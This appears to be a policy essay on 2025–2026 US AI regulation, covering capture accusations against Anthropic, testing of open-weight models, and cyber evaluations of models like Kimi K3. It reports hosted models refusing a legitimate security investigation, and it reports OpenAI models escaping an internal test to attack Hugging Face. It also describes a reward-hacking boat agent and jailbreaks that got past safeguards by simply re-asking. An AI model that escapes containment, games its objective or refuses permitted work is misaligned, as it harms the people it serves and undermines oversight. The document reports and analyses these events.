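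Amodei replies that he wants stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, which would slow the leaders and help challengers, including open-weight developers, catch up. That would help a company that is a year behind. But he also supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, so the advantage would shrink just as the challenger became a serious competitor.

Anthropic has campaigned against Chinese companies' use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Lambert, who builds open models, called that campaign largely regulatory capture in Interconnects, because the only remedies on offer would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. Anthropic replies that it objects to an authoritarian state catching up through distillation, whether or not the resulting models are open.

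### Why a benefit does not prove a pretext

Anthropic's talk of safety need not be a pretext, even if it asks for rules and some of them would hurt its rivals more. A company whose founders fear AI will probably hire testers, write safety procedures and keep its weights private. A law that requires testing and procedures will then cost it less than it costs a rival that did none of this. An honest company and a cynical one could ask for the same law and gain the same advantage, so no one can tell from the advantage whether a company is honest.

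Better evidence comes from what Anthropic's leaders said before they had a product to sell. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, Clark and Amodei published a post about an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing and catching fire. They took this as a sign of how AI could pursue the wrong goal. Anthropic did not exist yet, so it is hard to believe that they invented the fear for commercial reasons. That doesn't rule out commercial motives now.

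Warnings about AI can also be good advertising, and Anthropic's sales have not suffered. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which was scathing about both sides, said many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that such warnings make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful.

A sincere company can still propose an unfair rule. If it believes in its own precautions, it will tend to see them as the sensible minimum for everybody, and it may not notice that a smaller rival could reach the same level of safety more cheaply. Lawmakers should therefore check the text of a rule for costs to rivals even when they trust the company that proposed it. It is also possible for a cynical company to propose a good rule. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, writes from the left and shares the suspicion of Anthropic and OpenAI,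 but he wants the government to regulate without leaving the solution to them.

In September 2026, Sacks proposed a test of sincerity for Amodei and other AI leaders, who had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If they wanted to slow down, Sacks wrote, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and preferred product liability to an approval process.

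Turning down Sacks's offer would not prove that a company is insincere. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer, and antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Sacks still has a point about the waiver, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that are already ahead. But his preference for liability is in tension with his support for open models, whose developers have the least control over what users do.

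### The fight over state laws

The capture charge also supported the federal policy of stopping states from regulating AI. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would stifle innovation and help China. A start-up that sells in every state may need to hire lawyers to follow dozens of different rules, while Google already has lawyers. This is the administration's best argument against state regulation. It works well against laws that cover small businesses, but not against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put nearly all their duties on the largest developers. Both laws also let regulators accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of the state's.

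In 2025 the administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and about a week later, on 19 December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act.

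Anthropic opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal rules in exchange. By June 2026 the company wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI said that it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz funded political committees that opposed strict state rules, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the one Andreessen Horowitz backed. Amodei recalled in August 2026 that most of the industry had until recently wanted to override all state regulation with no apparent federal replacement.

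These positions don't fit Vance's suspicion well. Anthropic asked for state rules, but several other incumbents resisted or only tolerated them. Blocking SB 53 would free a few of the largest companies from requirements that hardly affect anyone else.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks, a venture capitalist, has his own financial interests in AI. The White House gave him ethics waivers in 2025 that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some investments. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Many such companies would gain from cheap models and light regulation. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

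Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocked Sacks for worrying about every case of regulatory capture except his own. 404 Media made the same complaint about Sacks and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and had endorsed Sacks's attacks. It said that working for the president was a better way to shape the rules than anything Anthropic had tried. These criticisms don't show that Sacks is wrong, but if he treats Anthropic's commercial interest as proof of bad faith, others can judge him the same way.

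Companies that gain from open models have organised too. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft that urged Washington not to restrict such models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run them on. The signatories appealed to the public interest, noting that open-source software supports most of the internet and is used by the American military. That history is accurate regardless of their commercial interests.

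Forlini (2026) asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether the companies that signed the letter meant it. OpenAI is the most puzzling signatory. It makes its money mainly from closed models, and two days earlier Axios had described it as united with Anthropic against open ones. Anthropic did not sign, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quoted Amodei calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A company could agree with Amodei, sign the letter and still lobby for a test that the best open-weight models would fail.

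## Did federal policy in 2026 favour open-weight models over closed ones?

In 2026 the Trump administration treated American open-weight developers more gently than closed labs. Its scheme for testing powerful AI models before release, finished in August, left out open-weight models, although Anthropic had wanted tests for both kinds. In June the administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models, and by July it was reportedly deciding who could have early access to new models. But much of the difference came from officials' alarm about hacking, and the models that were best at hacking were all closed. The gentler treatment did not extend to Chinese open-weight developers, whom officials accused of theft and considered sanctioning.

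### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to military systems, after a dispute unrelated to regulatory capture. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies took Anthropic's side and urged their own employers to refuse the same demands.

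Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California found that the one parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

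The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument also favours open weights, whether or not the Pentagon intended it to, because a military that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry that the supplier will change it or object to how soldiers use it.

### The June order and the June shutdown

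Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to see him sign an almost identical draft in May, then abruptly postponed the signing. The main change was to how long the government would have a new model before other trusted partners received it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

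Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, it is very different from the "DMV for AI" that Sacks accused Amodei of wanting.

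Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to AI models without a licensing system. Five senators describe these events in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). On 12 June the department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody within hours. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Officials let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

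There was no legal contradiction, because the order's ban on licensing limits only what the order itself authorises, and agencies kept the powers they already had. But a developer reading the word "voluntary" in early June would have misjudged the risk it faced.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that in July the White House was using a programme called Gold Eagle to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, each company had chosen its own early users. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

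The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real. They complained that nobody could predict what the government would do, and that customers would respond by choosing Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. That is weak evidence, since a share price reflects what investors expect rather than what customers have installed. Their reasoning is stronger, because a company that builds its business on a closed model now has to consider what its supplier's government might do.

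Still, the events of June do not show that officials preferred open weights. Officials acted against the models that worried them most, and no American open-weight model had comparable hacking ability. The August framework is better evidence because it treats models differently depending on how their developers release them.

### Who has to submit a model for testing?

White House staff went through the new framework with more than ten technology companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. People familiar with the framework thought companies and officials could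 disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant.

Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the tests would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a soft compliance system, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. What happened to Anthropic in June gives her view some support.

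The exemption for open-weight models is well attested, but it may not last. Three people familiar with the policy described it to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Two people who knew what was said at the meeting also confirmed that government advisers had told the companies there would be no tests of open-weight models "for now", according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. That article, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, is also the source of Ji's remarks.

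The administration could extend the framework to open-weight models without asking Congress. The June order does not mention open weights, and it defines a covered model by hacking ability alone. Open-weight models are exempt only under the framework, which officials wrote and can rewrite. A revised framework would still be voluntary in name, since the order does not authorise compulsory permission for the "publication" of models. It could work much as it does for closed models, with the developer handing over the model before publishing the weights.

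Only a small circle can check any of this, because the White House has kept the framework's text secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, and CBS News (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. The order requires the hacking tests to be classified, which makes sense because a published test would tell attackers what to aim for and let developers train for it. That explains keeping the threshold secret, but not hiding who is covered, how long the tests take or how a company can appeal, and the order does not require secrecy about those.

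*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the administration's unpublished framework favoured established companies, a complaint the administration had itself made about others. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. The largest companies had heard the rules explained at a White House meeting, including Nvidia and Meta, which both release open-weight models. Most open-source developers had missed this preview, so it was mainly the smaller ones who did not know the rules. A start-up that plans to publish a strong model next year would want to know where the threshold is in case the exemption ends.

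### The objection to exempting open weights

Nobody can recall released weights. Even July's open letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft, concedes that they are "beyond the original developer's control". Yet the framework requests tests only for closed models, which a developer can still withdraw after release, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

How urgent this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

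The institute ran two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model had to break into by itself. One of them, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks.

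DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but its safeguards barely hindered the testers, who just asked again. One long attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19, against about $85 for the closed models it was compared with, though it did not get as far as the best of them.

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. The institute does not know whether open-weight developers will match them within four to seven months, as they did with earlier models. If they do, defenders will have had perhaps half a year to fix the flaws such models can find. That might be enough time for a large bank, but probably not for a rural hospital with old software and no security staff.

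### The case for the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can answer that the government would usually learn little from testing an open-weight model. If the best closed models reached the same level of hacking skill months earlier, the NSA has already seen it and can warn defenders. Most open-weight models would also fall below the "state-of-the-art" threshold, so the government would not test them even without an exemption.

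That answer holds as long as open-weight models trail closed ones. But it means the exemption makes a practical difference only when an open-weight model reaches the frontier, which is when a test would be most useful. Until then, the exemption gives small developers and their investors certainty. Without it, a small developer cannot know whether it is close to a classified threshold, and investors may hesitate to fund a model that the government might ask the developer to hold back.

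Defenders also need models that will analyse real attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how hosted commercial models blocked the requests, because the material was full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would normally take days. The stolen passwords and attack data stayed on those computers, which would have been a good reason to use an open-weight model even if the closed ones had accepted the requests.

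Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused to help investigate the attack were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. All of these models were closed, while the model that did investigate the attack was a Chinese open-weight one, which strengthened the case for open weights. That month, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

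The episode proves less about testing models before release. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model, and a test would not have made one unavailable unless the government also blocked its release. Closed labs could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators versions of their models with fewer filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The August framework would not have stopped the attack either, because the OpenAI models escaped during the company's own testing, and at least one of them was still unreleased.

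### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that it was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It topped programming rankings within a day of its launch.

The model performed less well at hacking. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it with the British institute and published the results on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the weights (CAISI, 2026).

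| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws it used to take full control (of 41) | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though its average results were reassuring. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders and set off no alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. However, an attacker who runs the model cheaply against many networks does not need it to succeed every time.

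Here a government tested an open-weight model before its weights came out, which is close to what critics of the exemption want for American models. The case also shows the limits of testing, because Moonshot published on schedule and Washington had no power to prevent it.

### Talk of bans and sanctions

Some in the administration wanted to act against the Chinese developers. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List the year before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. By late July 2026, the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models for allegedly stealing technology from closed American ones, according to Deeptonews' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Kratsios also alleged a breach of export controls. Moonshot has not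 disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3.

Sanctions could hurt Moonshot, but they could not recall Kimi K3 now that it has been released. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the model, but criminals would ignore it. Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer, so most businesses would rent it from a cloud provider, and banning cloud providers from offering it would cut those businesses off quickly. That might be justified if the worry is a hidden backdoor in a hospital's software, but it would do little about hackers.

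Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House before joining OpenAI, predicted that Washington would create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. Even without a ban, a bank's lawyers will advise against installing a Chinese model now if they think sanctions might force the bank to replace it next year. Ball's prediction could be right even though his employer would benefit, as would American developers of open-weight models.

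Sacks, still one of Trump's science advisers, objected. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to fix, and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. Kimi K3's compliance with such requests is also what worried the government's testers. His second argument is about closed models. If excessive caution drives customers to Chinese models, the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos, ordered by the administration he advises, did more harm than any rule on open weights.

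### The industry's appeals

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published the open letter against restricting open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these closed labs would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had still not signed.

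The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique. They wanted the government to deal with actual theft through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". They were responding directly to officials who were considering sanctions, and their position suited companies that build products on Chinese models.

Lobbying continued after the August exemption. That month the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that companies need both open and proprietary models and should be free to choose between them. On 2 December it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Congress was the sensible place to ask, because the White House can withdraw an exemption in an unpublished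 framework at any time, and a company planning to rely on open-weight models for ten years would want firmer protection.
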